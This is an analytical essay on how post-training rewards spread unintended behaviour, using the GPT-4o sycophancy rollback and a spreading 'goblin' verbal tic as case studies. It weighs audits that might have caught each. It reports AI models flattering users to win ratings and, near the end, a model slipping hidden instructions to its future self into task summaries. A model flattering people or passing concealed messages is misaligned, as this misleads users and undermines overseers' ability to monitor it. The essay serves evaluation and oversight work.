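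A habit can also spread directly, without anyone reusing the answers. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on answers that always included the word "Goblin", with the same system prompt before every question. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B then mentioned goblins in 60% of answers with the prompt and 51% with other prompts. With a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which seems similar to Nerdy, the gap between the two rates in one experiment was 62 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to the prompt used in training.

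Zhao and colleagues propose that a habit spreads when the training prompt evokes a character close to the model's default one. They trained 120 models across four habits and 15 prompts. The further a prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its default state, the less the habit spread. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

On that theory, the goblin mentions should have stayed largely within a personality as distinctive as Nerdy. OpenAI's findings may not conflict with this, because OpenAI compared relative increases. If mentions tripled both with and without the Nerdy instructions, a rate of 3% with them would become 9%, a rate of 0.04% without them would become 0.12%, and the habit would still look concentrated in Nerdy.

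Earlier rounds of training may also have made it easier for the habit to spread. Zhao and colleagues found that sycophancy taught under some prompts spread more widely if they had first taught the model to mention goblins without any system prompt. The gap between the trained prompts and the rest fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. A developer who tests how far a reward's effects spread in one round therefore can't assume that they will spread no further in the next.

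They also tested a possible remedy, which penalises the model for changing the answers it gives without a system prompt. For the Llama model trained as a helpful assistant, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 51% to 6%, while mentions under the training prompt stayed above 60%. However, the habit was far stronger than the one at OpenAI, and they taught it by example instead of through a slightly biased reward.

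### Each check applied to the two cases

Nobody has rerun either case with the checks described in earlier sections, so the table and the discussion below it are inferences from the published accounts.

| Check | GPT-4o update | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Before training: a new use of thumbs data, and its weight | Nothing unusual at first; later, the origin of some fine-tuning examples |
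| Share comparison | Before training: a smaller share for the primary signal | Probably nothing |
| Anchor set | Before training: a new preference for flattery, if the combined reward scored suitable pairs | Probably nothing |
| Feature audit | Before training: praise more common in liked answers | Before training with the Nerdy reward, if it covered rare words |
| Breakdown by source | Before release: users and expert testers disagreed | Possibly in November 2025 |
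| Trial run | Before release, if it included questions about sycophancy | During training, if somebody counted the word |

For GPT-4o, OpenAI would have learned little about the source from a provenance record. The weights in the record would have been more useful, because a team could have used them to calculate how far the primary signal's share had fallen. That drop would have been a good reason to look closer before training, though the team could not have predicted flattery from the figure alone.

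The same two checks would probably have missed the goblins. OpenAI hasn't said how much of its training used the Nerdy reward, but if the share was as small as the Nerdy personality's share of responses, which was 2.5%, no ordinary threshold would have flagged it. Records could have helped later, when OpenAI found goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. If each model-written example had been stored with its personality prompt and the reward used to select it, the team could have traced some of the goblin examples to Nerdy. Others would have shown no link to Nerdy in the records, because a model that had already picked up the habit could have written them without a personality prompt.

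Repeating old judgements on an anchor set would probably have shown no change in either case, since neither account mentions a judge that started scoring the same answers differently. But for GPT-4o, OpenAI could have used both the old and new combinations of rewards to score the same pairs of answers, one frank and one flattering. In the invented example above, the flattering answer's lead would have gone from −0.40 to +0.16. This requires no training of the chat model, so it is probably the least compute-intensive check that would have exposed the problem. OpenAI would have had to think of including such pairs, but its published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

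OpenAI would have had to adapt a feature audit to the thumbs data, because users rate single answers instead of pairs. It could have compared liked and disliked answers to similar prompts. It would quite likely have found more praise and agreement in the liked ones, since Anthropic found that potentially distorting conversations with Claude received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average.

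OpenAI's comparison of creature and non-creature answers was a feature audit, run months after the reward had taken effect. An earlier audit might still have missed the habit, because the published methods tend to discard rare patterns. Counting every word in each new model's answers would be a more reliable way to catch such a tic. If "goblin" appeared in 1 in 10,000 answers before GPT-5.1, detecting a 175% rise would take about 100,000 answers from each version, or 400,000 after correcting for tests on 50,000 different words. ChatGPT produces far more than that, but ordinary evaluation sets are much smaller. The 2,750 answers in the stance test by Bhatia and colleagues would typically include at most one containing the word.

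Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it had feedback broken down by source. Users liked the model, but expert testers had doubts. Version 12 of Meta's character model showed a similar split, with different win rates on user and internal traffic. The decision-makers at OpenAI knew about the disagreement and sided with the users. Another measurement of the same kind would not have helped without a rule for what to do when the sources conflict.

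The breakdown by personality provided the crucial clue in the goblin case. OpenAI could have run it in November, when it first counted the word, though it has not published figures showing whether the Nerdy personality already stood out then. It also has not said when GPT-5.5 began training, so finding the cause earlier might still have been too late for that model.

A trial run for GPT-4o would have compared the full update with a copy trained without the thumbs reward. Adding only that reward to the old recipe might have shown nothing alarming, as in the invented example. The trial would also have needed a test for sycophancy, or the flattering copy could have scored as well as the final model did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. A similar comparison with a copy trained without the Nerdy reward could have revealed the spread of goblin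 mentions, but only to a team already looking for creature words in answers written without the Nerdy instructions.

OpenAI could have caught the flattery by measuring the effect of a source it knew it had added. The goblins came from a small source whose effect grew as its outputs entered other data. To find them early, OpenAI would have had to search the models' answers for changes that nobody had predicted.

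### Criticism and later changes

Critics disagree about whether OpenAI should train on users' ratings at all. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* welcomes the detail in OpenAI's longer explanation but criticizes the company for not promising to stop using thumbs data as a reward. It quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thinks including any thumbs-up data is risky. Lambert blames a training set-up that had become more complex faster than the tests had. He describes the release as a training and evaluation error and rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose.

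OpenAI defended the signal by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but this defence doesn't apply to thumbs-up clicks. A developer could keep only the thumbs-down clicks. This might reduce the incentive to flatter, but it would need testing too, because people also click thumbs-down on answers that tell them they are wrong.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good, and give more weight to expert testers. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* goes further, proposing that expert testers be able to block a release unless someone persuades them otherwise, and that OpenAI test for every behaviour in its guidelines. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025)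 that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asks what such tests would have shown and whether the replacement model was any better.

None of these tests would probably have found the goblins, because no guideline or evaluation would have mentioned them. *The goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed the habit because it involved a single searchable noun, and that most such leaks will be harder to see, such as a change in how a model frames an ambiguous question. Andreea makes a similar point about the original complaint in November, when users said the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI's account explains the creatures but not whether the overfamiliarity had grown for the same reason.

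OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour. Its account doesn't describe them or give results for a model trained entirely after the fixes. Even with the words filtered out, the model might keep the same whimsical style and express it with different words.

*'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a framework in September 2026 for reporting misaligned behaviour sooner, whether or not it has explained or fixed the cause. OpenAI published six incidents from the previous six months at the same time. In one, an unreleased model slipped instructions to its future self into summaries of its own work on long tasks, in 27 cases during training. It is unclear whether a verbal tic would count as misaligned behaviour under the framework. If so, and had the framework existed in November 2025, OpenAI could have reported the 175% rise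 in mentions of goblins then, instead of five months later.
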